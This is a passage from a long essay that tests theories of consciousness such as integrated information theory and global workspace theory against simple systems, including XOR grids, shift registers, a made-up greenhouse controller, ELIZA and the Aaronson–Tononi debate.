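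The past of both gates together is a third candidate. The probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The least damaging cut disconnects one of the two gates and changes them to 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which again moves 1/6 of the probability by one bit. So all three candidates score 1/6, although the theory allows the AND gate only one cause.

The OR gate is at 0, so both gates must have been at 0, and the same three candidate causes again tie at 1/2. Even before we consider effects, there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to choose causes for the two gates. The calculation of Φ for the whole system uses the chosen causes, so different choices can produce different values.

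A programmer can tell the software which candidate to prefer, such as the one that covers more gates. The software then prints a single number, which partly reflects that preference. If the theory permits both zero and a positive value, it doesn't even determine whether the system is conscious.

Hanson and Walker's result concerns version 3.0 of IIT. Version 4.0's rule for choosing between candidate states removes some ties, but it can't separate candidates that also tie on integrated information. Symmetrical circuits easily produce such ties. IIT's developers could fix this problem completely without giving up anything they believe, which isn't true of the disagreement over the tollbooths' encodings.

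### Counting patterns in brain recordings

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, so researchers use simpler quantities, which Barrett and colleagues insist on calling proxies rather than approximations. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because physicists can calculate how much their predictions for a rocket will differ. Economists use gross domestic product as a proxy for living standards, although no formula connects the two. Measures of brain activity are likewise proxies for Φ, because nobody can bound the error when Φ is undefined for a brain.

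*Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) compares several practical measures with Φ in model systems small enough to calculate Φ exactly. Toy systems are well suited to this comparison, but measures that agree on a few logic gates may not agree on a cortex.

Lempel–Ziv complexity is a common measure of how varied a signal is. A researcher converts the recording into 0s and 1s, for example by marking whether each value is above the signal's average, and then counts the distinct patterns needed to build the sequence. *Assessing randomness and complexity in human motion trajectories* gives the example 01001101010111001001, which divides into 0, 1, 00, 11, 0101, 0111, 0010 and 01, so its complexity is 8. A sequence of the same length that alternates between 0 and 1 has a complexity of 3, because everything after the first two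 digits repeats them.

*Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* notes the measure's success in tracking disorders of consciousness. But *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics* explains that irregular signals score high because they contain many different patterns. Random noise is as irregular as a signal can be, so a long series of coin tosses scores close to the maximum.

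A simple circuit can imitate the coin tosses. In a shift register, a row of bits moves one place along at each step. The last bit drops out, and a new one enters at the start. If the new bit is the XOR of certain bits in the row, the register can pass through every state except all zeros before it repeats. A four-bit register needs one XOR gate and produces the 15-digit sequence 100010011010111. A 16-bit register needs three XOR gates and produces 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 digits before repeating, which takes over a minute at a thousand steps per second.

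Over any shorter stretch, Lempel–Ziv complexity gives the register's output almost the same score as coin tosses. The measure estimates the length of a sequence's shortest description, but it detects only repeated patterns, and the register's short rule doesn't show up as repetition. Anyone who treated the score as a measure of consciousness would have to rank the register, with its 16 bits and three gates, as more conscious than a waking brain. Researchers who use the score on patients don't need to accept this ranking, because they claim only that the score is informative about brains.

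### Measuring the response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is meant to keep the useful part of this idea while excluding noise. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to a person's head and record the brain's electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. They repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, which tends to cancel out unrelated activity, and keep only the activity that reliably follows the pulse. They then measure how compressible the pattern of responses is across the brain and over time.

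The score is high only if the pulse has widespread effects that differ from place to place. Barrett and colleagues report that in people who are anaesthetised or in deep sleep, the response stays near the site of the pulse and looks similar at different electrodes. In conscious people, it spreads further and varies more. Doctors use the index to assess brain-injured patients who can't communicate. IIT's supporters find the results encouraging, though Barrett and colleagues note that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably global workspace theory, explain them just as well.

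The shift register's score depends heavily on the averaging. Suppose we repeatedly set one of its bits to 1, with the other bits in a random state each time, and average the results. The 1 moves along the row until it drops out. Whenever an XOR gate combines it with other bits, their randomness hides it, so we see only one simple pulse in a short recording. The register therefore gets a low score, as it should if the index is meant to exclude random-looking activity.

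With a simulated register, we could compare the disturbed run with an identical undisturbed one, which is impossible with a brain. If we flip one bit, the difference between the two runs follows the same XOR rule as the register. The response then looks like 65,535 random digits and gets a very high score. Both procedures measure the complexity of the response to a pulse, so anyone who applies the index to a machine has to say which procedure they used and justify it.

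### Phua's artificial agents

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, trained small neural networks to move around a simulated grid, remember two cues and report them when prompted. One type of agent was feed-forward and another was recurrent. A third had a global workspace with four memory slots of 16 numbers each, whose contents it broadcast to the part that chose its actions. Phua trained 20 agents of each type by having them imitate a program that always chose the right action.

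Phua then used PCI-A, a measure modelled on PCI. It adds a burst of noise to the agent's internal state, records the states that follow, converts them into 0s and 1s and compresses them with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm. The workspace agents scored less than half as much as the others, although they should have scored highest if tighter coupling between an agent's parts makes its response to a disturbance more complex.

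| Agent | Mean PCI-A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Global workspace | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Phua offers several explanations. A shared workspace makes the activity that depends on it more repetitive, and so easier to compress. It may also return the agent to a few useful states after a disturbance. Agents without a workspace may produce complicated activity because they are failing at the task. The cues reached an agent only through the workspace, so these agents performed at about the level of chance, while the workspace agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5 percent of trials.

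The feed-forward agent's score is the strangest of the three. This agent has no memory, so a disturbance inside it can outlast the step in which it occurs only by changing an action and hence what the agent sees next. A high score therefore can't reflect a lasting response within its network. Phua describes the pulse as noise added to the workspace but doesn't explain where the pulse was applied in the two types of agent that have no workspace. PCI-A also measures all the activity after the pulse, without the averaging that PCI uses to remove activity the pulse didn't cause, so it has the same weakness of Lempel–Ziv complexity that PCI was supposed to correct.

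Phua tried to correct for this by subtracting the score on incorrect trials from the score on correct ones. A measure of how widely the workspace shares information accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how much agents' performance dropped in unfamiliar conditions, and adding the corrected score raised this by only about 2 percentage points.

Phua doesn't think the result refutes PCI or IIT, and recommends that researchers find out which pulses and recordings work in artificial systems before they rely on such scores. The result may not conflict with IIT. It looks like a reversal only if the workspace agent is the most integrated of the three, and Phua did not calculate Φ for any of them. The workspace agent may not be the most integrated, because every signal has to pass through its workspace, and bottlenecks like this were one reason for the toy computer's low score.

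## Simple programs that meet functional and behavioural criteria

Phua's agents learned to use their workspace through training, but a programmer can also write a small workspace directly, in about thirty lines of code. We can use programs like this to test theories that define consciousness by what a system does. These theories have no formula to calculate, so we have to compare the program with the theory's wording, and the verdict usually depends on how strictly we read a few words.

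### A greenhouse controller

A made-up program that looks after a greenhouse has three processes, each with its own sensor. The heat process works a vent, the water process runs a sprinkler, and the light process moves a blind. At every step, each process produces a short message and a bid, a number that represents how urgent the message is. The heat process bids one point for every degree above 22 °C. The water process bids one point for every 5 percentage points that soil moisture is below 50 percent. The light process bids 4 points if the daylight is too weak.

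The program copies the message with the highest bid to all three processes, which can use it in their own rules. A fourth process, the recorder, then stores which message won. If a gardener presses a key, the program prints what the recorder has stored.

Suppose the temperature is 31 °C, soil moisture is 40 percent and daylight is strong. The bids are 9, 2 and 0, so every process receives the message "too hot". The heat process opens the vent, the water process doubles the next watering because heat dries the soil, and the light process lowers the blind a little. Later, the temperature is 24 °C and soil moisture is 30 percent. The bids are now 2, 4 and 0, so every process receives "too dry" instead. The heat process still detects slight warmth and keeps the vent open, but no other process receives this information and the recorder doesn't store it. The warmth therefore affects what the program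 does but not what it reports, like the unseen arrow in a masking experiment.

### Checking the wording

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criteria of global workspace theory as a central store of representations with a broadcasting mechanism that makes selected information widely available to specialised processes. The greenhouse program seems to meet all of these criteria. Its central store holds one message at a time, which is selected by the bids, and the program copies that message to every process. Each process has its own job.

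They summarise higher-order theory as a test for internal representations of the system's own mental states. The recorder's entry describes the program's state, not the greenhouse. If a broken sensor reads 31 °C in a cold greenhouse, "too hot" still wins, and the recorder's entry of "too hot" is correct. If a bug made the recorder store "too dry" instead, the entry would be wrong even if the soil were dry.

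We can also separate the two theories by deleting parts of the program. Without the recorder, the program still has a workspace but no longer represents its own state. It looks after the plants exactly as before and loses only the ability to answer the gardener. If we keep the recorder but stop the copying, the program still represents its own state but no longer has a workspace, and the water process stops responding to heat.

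A defender of either theory can reject these verdicts by reading the words more strictly.

| Word | A reading the program satisfies | A reading it doesn't satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Each process has its own job | Each process has a substantial ability, such as vision or language |
| Broadcast | Every process receives a copy | Every process can use the information flexibly, including for new problems |
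| Represent | The entry depends on the state and can be wrong | The system has concepts and reasons with the entry |
| Mental state | Any internal state that guides behaviour | A perception, thought or feeling |

"Specialised" is the easiest to dispute. All three processes compare a number with a target, so one piece of code could run all of them with different settings. If specialised processes have to compute in different ways, the program arguably has none.

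"Broadcast" matters more, because it is supposed to explain consciousness. Sending copies isn't enough to count as broadcasting, since the program would still send them if every process ignored them. The receiving processes do use the copies here, but each has only one or two fixed rules for using them, which is far short of the flexible sharing that Dehaene and Naccache describe. Many possible programs lie between these two cases, and the word "broadcast" doesn't determine which of them qualify.

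A very loose reading would even allow a program with no processes at all. The sensors have a limited number of possible readings, so a programmer could write a table that lists the right vent, sprinkler and blind settings for every combination of readings and previous message. Some researchers have said that a giant lookup table could implement a workspace. Albantakis asks what behaviour would demonstrate this, and points out that nobody has a principled method for telling which input–output functions imply a workspace. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels for describing a system, including its behaviour and its computations. The table matches the greenhouse program in behaviour, but only the greenhouse program selects and copies a message, so a workspace theorist should place the theory at the computational level.

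This problem of wording also arises with much larger programs. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* reports that in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced "a global workspace in language models". Its researchers had found an internal space in the language model Claude, which they called the J-space, that is strongly connected to the rest of the network and makes information available to it. That fits the loose reading of "broadcast", and whether it fits a stricter one depends on what the rest of the network can do with the information.

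The greenhouse program meets a fairly demanding standard for "represent", since its recorder can be wrong. But higher-order theorists can ask whether "too hot" is a mental state. If it isn't, the recorder represents only an ordinary state of a machine, as a car's fuel gauge does. The objection is reasonable, but it means the theory needs a separate account of what makes a state mental. Printing "I feel too hot" instead of "too hot" would not answer the objection, because only the printed text would change.

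### Rey's doubts about consciousness

In *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness*, written mainly for psychobiologists, the philosopher Georges Rey (1983) used a modest program to question whether consciousness exists. He considered abilities that people treat as signs of consciousness, such as having beliefs and preferences, acting on them rationally, using language and knowing one's own thoughts, and argued that a programmer could give them all to an ordinary computer.

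The program, which wouldn't have to be clever, would store sentences in a formal language, some of them from sensors. It would draw conclusions from them by rules of logic and induction, then use decision theory to choose the action that best served its preferences. For introspection, it would also store sentences about its own sentences. Alongside "it is raining", for example, it might store "I believe that it is raining".

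Most people would deny that this computer was conscious, and the usual response is to look for what the criteria leave out. Rey instead asks what reason we have to think that we have the missing thing ourselves. The abilities on the list seem to explain what we do and say, including our claims to be conscious, which the program could also make. He concludes that if consciousness is something beyond these abilities, we have reason to doubt that even people have it.

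One way to resist the argument is to accept that the program is conscious and so lacks nothing. Another is to say that we are aware of our experience directly, so our belief in it doesn't rest on its explaining our behaviour. Rey can answer that the program might also store the sentence "I am directly aware of my experience". This shows that the sentence is poor evidence of experience for anyone else, but it gives a person with a headache little reason to doubt the headache. The dispute about feed-forward copies reaches the same deadlock.

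Rey also makes the program sound easier to write than it is. To reason about any subject, the program needs a rule for choosing the best hypothesis from whatever evidence it has. In 1983, nobody could write a rule that worked well outside narrow subjects. Rey could settle for a program that does this badly, but then a critic can say it has only a crude version of the abilities on the list. Even so, Rey's program is harder to exclude than the greenhouse controller, because it feeds its information into a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions, which is the condition Michel and Lau think most important.

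### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proposed the Conscious Turing Machine (2021) as a simple model of consciousness. They based it on the work of the psychologist Bernard Baars, who introduced global workspace theory and compared consciousness to a lit stage in front of an audience. In their machine, the stage is a short-term memory that holds one item at a time, and the audience is a very large number of processors. Albantakis considers it a true toy model because Blum and Blum put simplicity ahead of detailed resemblance to a brain.

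As in the greenhouse program, the processors compete to get an item onto the stage, but the highest bid doesn't always win. The items meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and each item's chance of winning a match is proportional to its bid. The winner goes on to the next match with the two bids added together. Suppose four items have bids of 9, 2, 4 and 5. The item with a bid of 9 beats the item with a bid of 2 with probability 9/11, and goes on with a combined bid of 11. It then meets the winner of the other pair, whose combined bid is 9, and wins with probability 11/20. Its overall chance is

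9/11 × 11/20 = 9/20,

which is exactly its share of the total of all four bids. An item's chance therefore doesn't depend on where it starts in the tournament. The machine sends the winning item to every processor, and Blum and Blum define its conscious awareness as the processors' reception of this broadcast.

The parts described so far would make the machine much like the greenhouse program, with more processes and an element of chance. But Blum and Blum also want to explain why being conscious feels like something, and to distinguish a machine that has feelings from one that simulates them. They give an important role to an inner language called Brainish, in which the processors exchange speech, images and sensations. According to Albantakis, however, Brainish remains to be developed, and Blum and Blum don't specify what the "feeling of consciousness" is. So a very small program can have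 the parts of the machine that they specify precisely.

Albantakis adds that Blum and Blum suggest IIT as a possible way to explain the feeling. This combination would be awkward because, under IIT, running the Conscious Turing Machine as a program on a conventional computer would not give it an experience of its own, for the same reasons that the 117-unit computer lacks its target's experience. Even if an engineer built the processors and the tournament as physical circuits, every broadcast would still have to pass through a memory that holds a single item, the kind of bottleneck that lowered the 117-unit computer's score.

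### A list of indicators

Another approach is to collect signs of consciousness from several theories instead of relying on one. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assumed computational functionalism and published a list of 14 indicator properties for assessing AI systems. Albantakis notes that the list could include recurrent processing theory only because they treated recurrence as a feature of the algorithm, not of the physical wiring.

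Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. A system should have specialised modules that can work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, and a broadcast that reaches all the modules. It should also be able to use the workspace to call on its modules one after another to carry out a complex task. On a lenient reading, the greenhouse program has all of these except the last. Its processes never request anything from one another, and the program never works through a problem in stages.

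The program does worse on the higher-order indicators. One of these requires the system to monitor its perceptions and distinguish reliable ones from noise. The recorder doesn't do this, since it stores the winning message whether or not the sensor is working. A programmer could arguably meet this requirement by adding one line that rejects any temperature more than ten degrees from the last reading. Another indicator requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which the program also lacks.

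Butlin and colleagues claim that a system with more of these indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but they don't treat any indicator as proof. Their 2025 successor to the list uses indicators to raise or lower our confidence that a system is conscious. A trivial program with three indicators would be a counterexample to a theory that called those three sufficient, but it isn't a counterexample to their claim. However, we can't work out from the list alone how confident to be that such a program is conscious. Albantakis says that many systems, from minimal examples to infants and patients with severe brain damage, fall into a grey area where the existing criteria don't settle the question.

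### ELIZA and graded evidence

The Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller and colleagues developed for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is meant to quantify this kind of evidence. It covers 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and looser ideas, such as that a system is more likely to be conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. For each stance, the model uses evidence about 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based, to estimate whether the system has general features such as attention or self-modelling. It then calculates the probability that the system is conscious according to that stance, and averages the results across stances.

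Shiller and colleagues recognise that there are "fairly trivial ways" to satisfy every stance. They therefore treat no indicator as necessary or sufficient. How much a feature *F* counts depends on two quantities. Its support is

Pr(*F* | conscious) / Pr(*F* | not conscious),

or how much more common the feature is among conscious systems. Its demandingness is the odds that an unconscious system lacks it. If a feature has strong support and is strongly demanding, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7, and finding that it is absent multiplies them by about 0.3. If the feature has strong support but is strongly undemanding, the figures are about 1.1 and 0.14.

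We can apply these figures to the greenhouse program, starting from the model's initial probability of 1/6, which is odds of 1 to 5. On a loose reading of "workspace", a great many ordinary programs have one, so the feature is undemanding. The greenhouse program has it, and the probability rises only from about 17 to 18 percent. On a strict reading, the feature is demanding and the program lacks it, so the probability falls to about 6 percent. (The real model combines many features, so these figures only illustrate the method.)

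This is a good answer to the objection that trivial programs refute a theory, because meeting an easy condition is now very weak evidence that a system is conscious. But to judge how demanding a feature is, someone has to estimate how common it is among unconscious systems, which means assuming which systems are unconscious. If every small program with a workspace were conscious, the loose version of the feature would be stronger evidence than these figures indicate. Every run of the model also treats a feature as either present or absent, so someone still has to decide how much of it is enough to count as present.

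Shiller and colleagues ran the model on humans, chickens, large language models from 2024, and ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a user typed and turning them into questions. People readily attributed understanding to it, which made it a standard warning against judging machines by their conversation. Shiller and colleagues included it to check whether the stances that favour consciousness in language models would also favour it in any program with slightly human-like behaviour.

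| System | Probability, equal weights | Probability, weighted by expert ratings | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the evidence changes the initial odds. For humans, a probability of 0.85 means odds of about 5.67, which is 28.33 times the initial odds of 0.2. The same calculation for ELIZA gives about 0.03. The published figure of 0.05 seems to come from rounding 0.006 up to 0.01 before dividing by 0.2. Either way, the evidence counts heavily against ELIZA.

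ELIZA's highest probability under any stance was 0.03, which came from a version of recurrent processing theory that accepts any kind of processing loop. The language models' probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. The stances that produced higher probabilities for the language models therefore didn't do so for ELIZA, even though both can hold a conversation of some kind.

Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities themselves seriously, because these depend on the starting value of 1/6, which the team chose partly to make differences between systems easy to see. The ranking of the four systems stayed the same for every starting value they tried. ELIZA's extremely low score is less secure, because very high and very low scores became much more moderate when the team used fewer categories for the strength of evidence. The model also treats related indicators as separate evidence,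 so it may count the same missing ability against ELIZA more than once. The researchers acknowledge this risk but think the model's structure reduces it.

They also supplied ELIZA's indicator values themselves, which they considered uncontroversial. That is reasonable for a program whose workings are public. But they then say that sensible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA give them more confidence in the model. They are checking the model by assuming that ELIZA is almost certainly not conscious, so its result for ELIZA can't independently support that assumption.

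ELIZA is also an easy case, because Weizenbaum didn't design it to satisfy a theory of consciousness. It has a competition of sorts, since the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence determines the reply. But it doesn't send the winning keyword to other processes, and it keeps no record of its own states. The greenhouse program would be a harder test, because someone could build it specifically to match the wording of two of the stances. Shiller and colleagues have not yet run the model on such a program.

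### A robot that works out which pill it took

ELIZA shows how easily conversation can mislead people, but some tests seem to require self-awareness. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a puzzle as one such test. In a version that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute staged in 2015, three small humanoid robots were told that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which prevents speech, and that the third had received a placebo. The pill was a tap on the head that switched off a robot's voice. An experimenter then asked the robots which pill they had received.

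At first, none of the robots has enough information to answer. The one that can still speak stands up and says that it doesn't know. After hearing itself say this, it announces that it now knows, because it can prove that it didn't receive the dumbing pill. A robot that received the dumbing pill can't speak, and this robot has just spoken, so it must have received the placebo. The robot has to recognise the voice as its own, because if another robot had spoken, it could conclude only that it had received a dumbing pill itself.

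Bringsjord aimed to build machines that pass tests of self-consciousness one at a time, using software that derives the answers by formal logic. He didn't claim that the robot had experiences, and he thinks no machine can have them.

A much simpler program could give the same performance. It would try to say "I don't know", check whether its microphone picked up a sound while its speaker was active, and announce "placebo" if it did. A phone does much the same when it plays a tone to test its speaker. Bringsjord's software is more impressive because it can apply its rules to other problems, but an audience can't see this from a single performance. A program written only for the original puzzle would fail if the puzzle were varied, though a programmer who knew the variations could prepare for those too.

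### Richer conditions and minimal consciousness

A workspace theorist can say that the greenhouse program models one part of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees the pictures alternately instead of together. Six model neurons can reproduce this alternation, but Doerig and colleagues call this a model of rivalry, not of consciousness. The greenhouse program might likewise model only the competition for a workspace.

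The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because global workspace theory is supposed to explain consciousness by competition and broadcasting. Doerig and colleagues also require a theory's mechanism to be both necessary and sufficient to explain the data about consciousness. If a workspace needs something else to be conscious, the theory should include it.

The best candidate is probably flexible use, because a workspace is supposed to let separate abilities combine to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. The greenhouse program waters more in the heat only because a programmer wrote that rule. A theorist could require a system of any size to find useful combinations that nobody wrote into it. This would exclude the greenhouse program for a reason based on the workspace's purpose, unlike the arbitrary thresholds proposed against the miniature workspace of neurons. It would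 still leave open how many new combinations are enough, and a small program that learned a single useful one would be a borderline case.

The theorist could instead accept that the program is minimally conscious. Albantakis, who generally favours this kind of response, points out that global workspace theorists would then have more to explain. If broadcasting produces consciousness, they need to say how an experience in a small workspace differs from one in a large one. In the greenhouse program, they could use the theory to identify "too hot" as conscious at one moment and "too dry" at another, but not to determine whether "too hot" feels anything like warmth. Proponents of IIT at least try to derive what an experience is like from a system's structure.

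In a 2017 article on machine consciousness, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider defined consciousness by two functions, making information available throughout a system and monitoring the system's own processing. Albantakis notes that this definition could in principle apply to machines but leaves open whether a machine that meets it has experiences. The greenhouse program has a crude version of both functions, so a theorist who accepts only this definition can call the program conscious in a limited sense, without taking a view on whether it feels anything.

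## Whether a verdict on a simple machine can refute a measure

The greenhouse program is the last of seven cases in which a simple system meets some theory's condition and gets a verdict that many people find hard to accept.

| System | Condition it meets | Verdict | Who accepts the verdict | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting circuits and XOR grids | High Φ | Conscious, with no upper limit on Φ | Tononi | The claim that high Φ is enough for consciousness |
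| Networks of two to nine neurons | Loops, resonance or broadcasting | Conscious, if the mechanism is enough | Lamme and IIT's developers, for minimal consciousness | Theories that name one simple mechanism |
| Two tollbooth circuits | The same eight states in the same order | Φ above zero in one, zero in the other | IIT's developers | The idea that Φ reflects what a machine does |
| A recurrent network and its feed-forward copy | The same outputs for the same inputs | Only the recurrent network is conscious | IIT's developers | The use of reports to test such theories |
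| A 117-unit computer and its target | The same sequence of states | Only the target is conscious as a whole | IIT's developers, and some functionalists | Functionalism if IIT is right, IIT if functionalism is right |
| Small networks under rival measures | Integration on some formulas | Conflicting scores, or several from one formula | Nobody, though a theorist can change the formula | The claim that integration is one definite quantity |
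| The greenhouse program and Rey's program | The wording of a functional theory | Conscious on a loose reading | Theorists who define consciousness purely by function | Loosely worded theories or, for Rey, belief in consciousness |

The grid, the tiny networks and the small programs, unlike the matched pairs, count against a theory only if they are not conscious, so a critic needs some reason to assume that they aren't.

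### Paradigm cases

Aaronson thinks a theory of consciousness should solve what he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem. It should identify which physical systems are conscious, and it should agree with common sense wherever common sense has a clear answer. It need not explain why any physical process comes with experience, which he thinks no scientific theory can do. In his view, it is clear by common sense that most humans are conscious, that dogs and horses are conscious to a lesser degree, and that rocks, livers and bacteria colonies are not conscious. It is equally clear that a room full of people has no mind of its own in addition to theirs. We would then use the theory to judge octopuses, fetuses and brain-damaged patients. He argues that, since no experiment gives direct access to consciousness, there may be nothing else for a theory to get right if it gets the clear cases wrong.

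He supports this with an analogy from mathematics. A continuous function is, roughly, one whose graph has no breaks. The precise definition has some surprising results. For example, *x* sin(1/*x*) is continuous at zero (if we set its value there to 0), but sin(1/*x*) is not. People can accept this because they had no firm opinion about such functions beforehand. But suppose someone proposed a definition on which *x*² has breaks at 17.5 and 42, while the function that rounds every number down to a whole number has none. We would reject the definition rather than treat this as a discovery. We learned what "continuous" means from examples like the curve of *x*² and the steps of the rounding function, so a definition that gets them wrong must be about something else.

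Aaronson makes the same point about temperature. If a new thermometer reads lower in boiling water than in ice, the thermometer is wrong, because we calibrate thermometers against ice and boiling water. Physicists now define heat in terms of molecular motion, which is far from the everyday idea of heat, but people could accept the definition partly because boiling water still came out hotter than ice.

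This seems right for any real paradigm case, but it is less clear that the XOR grid is one. Aaronson's own list of things that are clearly not conscious is a rock, a wall, a Reed–Solomon code and Microsoft Word, and nobody learned the word "conscious" by contrasting people with XOR grids. One of his readers suggested asking about particular experiences instead. IIT and common sense both imply that the grid feels no pain and smells no roses. Whether it could have a bare experience of space might be an unfamiliar question, like the one about *x* sin(1/*x*). But most people would find the idea of a rock having a bare experience of space just as absurd, and they would probably judge the grid the same way.

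Another reader, Adam McKenty, objected to the comparison with temperature. We can feel heat in all sorts of objects, but each of us observes consciousness in only one system. He imagined people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that it gets hot when someone plugs it in and switches it on. They could correctly apply this to other kettles, but they might also wrongly infer that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed but replied that heat should be compared to the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. That reply weakens Aaronson's case, because Tononi claims that the grid has an experience without showing any of those signs.

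Aaronson also suggested, partly as a joke, that the two sides use different terms, "paradigm-case consciousness" and "IIT consciousness". Separate terms would leave the dispute open, because both sides are asking whether it feels like anything to be the grid, not just how to use a word.

### Copernicus and the cerebellum

Tononi replied that people once found it obvious that the Sun goes around the Earth. He argued that we should judge a theory by how well it fits the facts, even if it offends common sense. Aaronson accepted that observable facts outweigh intuitions, but asked what the observable facts about consciousness are. Astronomers who disagreed about what moved could still agree on where a planet appeared in the sky, but researchers who disagree about whether the grid is conscious have no comparable observation of it.

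The Copernican theory also explained why the old view had seemed obvious, since a person on a turning Earth would see the Sun cross the sky. IIT's defenders can offer a similar explanation. Albantakis suggests that we link consciousness with intelligence only because the two go together in living things. If so, an unintelligent grid would seem an absurd candidate for consciousness whether or not it was conscious. This is a good reason to trust the intuition less, but it would help any theory that separates consciousness from intelligence, not just IIT.

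Aaronson's sharpest objection concerns the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi counts this in IIT's favour, because the cerebellum's modules lack sideways connections and so seem badly suited to integrating information. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious, since it might have a rich experience of its own that the rest of the brain can't report. Tononi would presumably appeal to what neuroscientists generally accept, but he doesn't let Aaronson appeal to general agreement that the grid isn't conscious. Aaronson argues that if Tononi can use the cerebellum's lack of consciousness to support IIT, critics can use the grid's to refute it.

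A reader named Matt defended Tononi by arguing that IIT is supposed to identify the boundaries of conscious systems, including the one that reports a person's experience. If she loses her cerebellum and reports almost no change, that is evidence that the cerebellum was outside that system, whether or not it had experiences of its own. Aaronson replied that this distinction doesn't matter, because the cerebellum's low Φ supports IIT only if the cerebellum has no consciousness at all.

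Both of them seem partly right. The patient's report supports IIT's claim about where her own conscious system ends, and Tononi can use it without contradicting what he says about the grid. But it doesn't support the claim that the cerebellum has a low Φ and therefore little or no consciousness, because she would report the same thing if her cerebellum had a high Φ and a separate mind. So her report isn't enough for Tononi to show that Φ measures the amount of consciousness in every system.

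Dreamless sleep is harder for Aaronson to use because, as he points out, it might contain experiences that people never remember. If a sleeper wakes and reports nothing, we can't tell from the report alone whether they had no experience or forgot one.

### Axioms and evidence from humans

Tononi prefers to start from his own experience rather than from a list of paradigm cases. He identifies properties that he thinks every experience has, turns them into requirements for a physical system, and derives Φ from them. He then tests the theory on well-established facts about human brains. Albantakis holds that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience and in healthy adults who can report theirs. On this view, the verdict on the grid is a consequence of a theory supported by other evidence, not a test of it.

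Aaronson has two main objections to the derivation. He is far less sure of Tononi's requirements than he is that people are conscious and his toaster isn't. He also can't find a step in the published papers that leads from the requirements to this particular formula. In 2014 he asked why the formula considers only divisions into two parts. Version 4.0 removes that limit, but this is one more change to the formula, and Aaronson also complains that the formula wouldn't keep changing if the requirements determined it.

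Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, raise the same problem and add that the axioms have changed, although IIT's developers call them irrefutable. Revising an axiom needn't be fatal to the theory, since people can describe an obvious truth badly at first. But it means the verdict on the grid depends on a formula that introspection supports less firmly than the word "axiom" suggests.

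The human evidence also fits other theories. Cerullo made up a deliberately trivial theory of consciousness and argues that it explains the same findings as well as IIT does. A theorist could also accept everything IIT implies about humans and add that only living brains are conscious. Reports from healthy adults would fit this theory as well as they fit IIT. Albantakis would call the addition arbitrary, and she may be right, but that objection rests on simplicity rather than on the data.

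In a comment on Aaronson's first post, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the task of constructing a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious from the task of constructing a correct theory. He considers the second more important and thinks it is the one IIT attempts. If intuitions about particular systems were our only guide to the truth, failure at the first task would be strong evidence of failure at the second. But Tononi can also appeal to introspection and to the simplicity and plausibility of the underlying principles. Chalmers said that the post gave him "some pause" and that he would wait for Tononi's answer before forming a definite view.

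He also separated whether a system is conscious from which experiences it has. A theory could give two systems the same degree of consciousness even if one only sees and the other only hears. This distinction matters for the grid because Tononi attributes only an experience of empty space to it, and much of what sounds absurd about a conscious grid comes from imagining that it has a person's rich experience.

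### Bizarre consequences in every theory

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that every well-developed theory of the mind has consequences that sound bizarre. Materialists, who think that minds are wholly physical, may find it hard to deny that some large groups of people are conscious. Dualists, who think that minds are something over and above the physical, have to say which animals have such minds and when in evolution those minds appeared. Schwitzgebel thinks this happens because our common-sense beliefs about the mind contradict one another, so no consistent theory can keep them all.

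Schwitzgebel has himself used a bizarre consequence to argue against IIT, in his post *Why Tononi Should Think That the United States Is Conscious*. Aaronson cites the post as making the same basic objection as his own argument from error-correcting circuits, but with a more debatable example. Under IIT's current rule about overlapping systems, the United States would not be conscious, provided that some citizen's brain has more integrated information than the country.

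If Schwitzgebel is right, learning that a theory has some bizarre consequence tells us almost nothing about whether the theory is true, because we would expect one either way. Still, some consequences are more bizarre than others. A theory on which a crab is conscious departs less from common sense than one on which a motionless grid could have a higher Φ than a person. A theorist can't dismiss every counterexample by saying that all theories are strange, because the same reply would protect a theory on which only teapots are conscious.

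### A limit on confidence

Probability theory restricts how anyone can combine an opinion about IIT with an opinion about the grid. Let T be the claim that IIT is true and G the claim that a suitable grid of XOR gates is conscious. If T entails G, then G is true in every situation in which T is true, and perhaps in some others. Therefore

P(G) = P(T) + P(G and not T),

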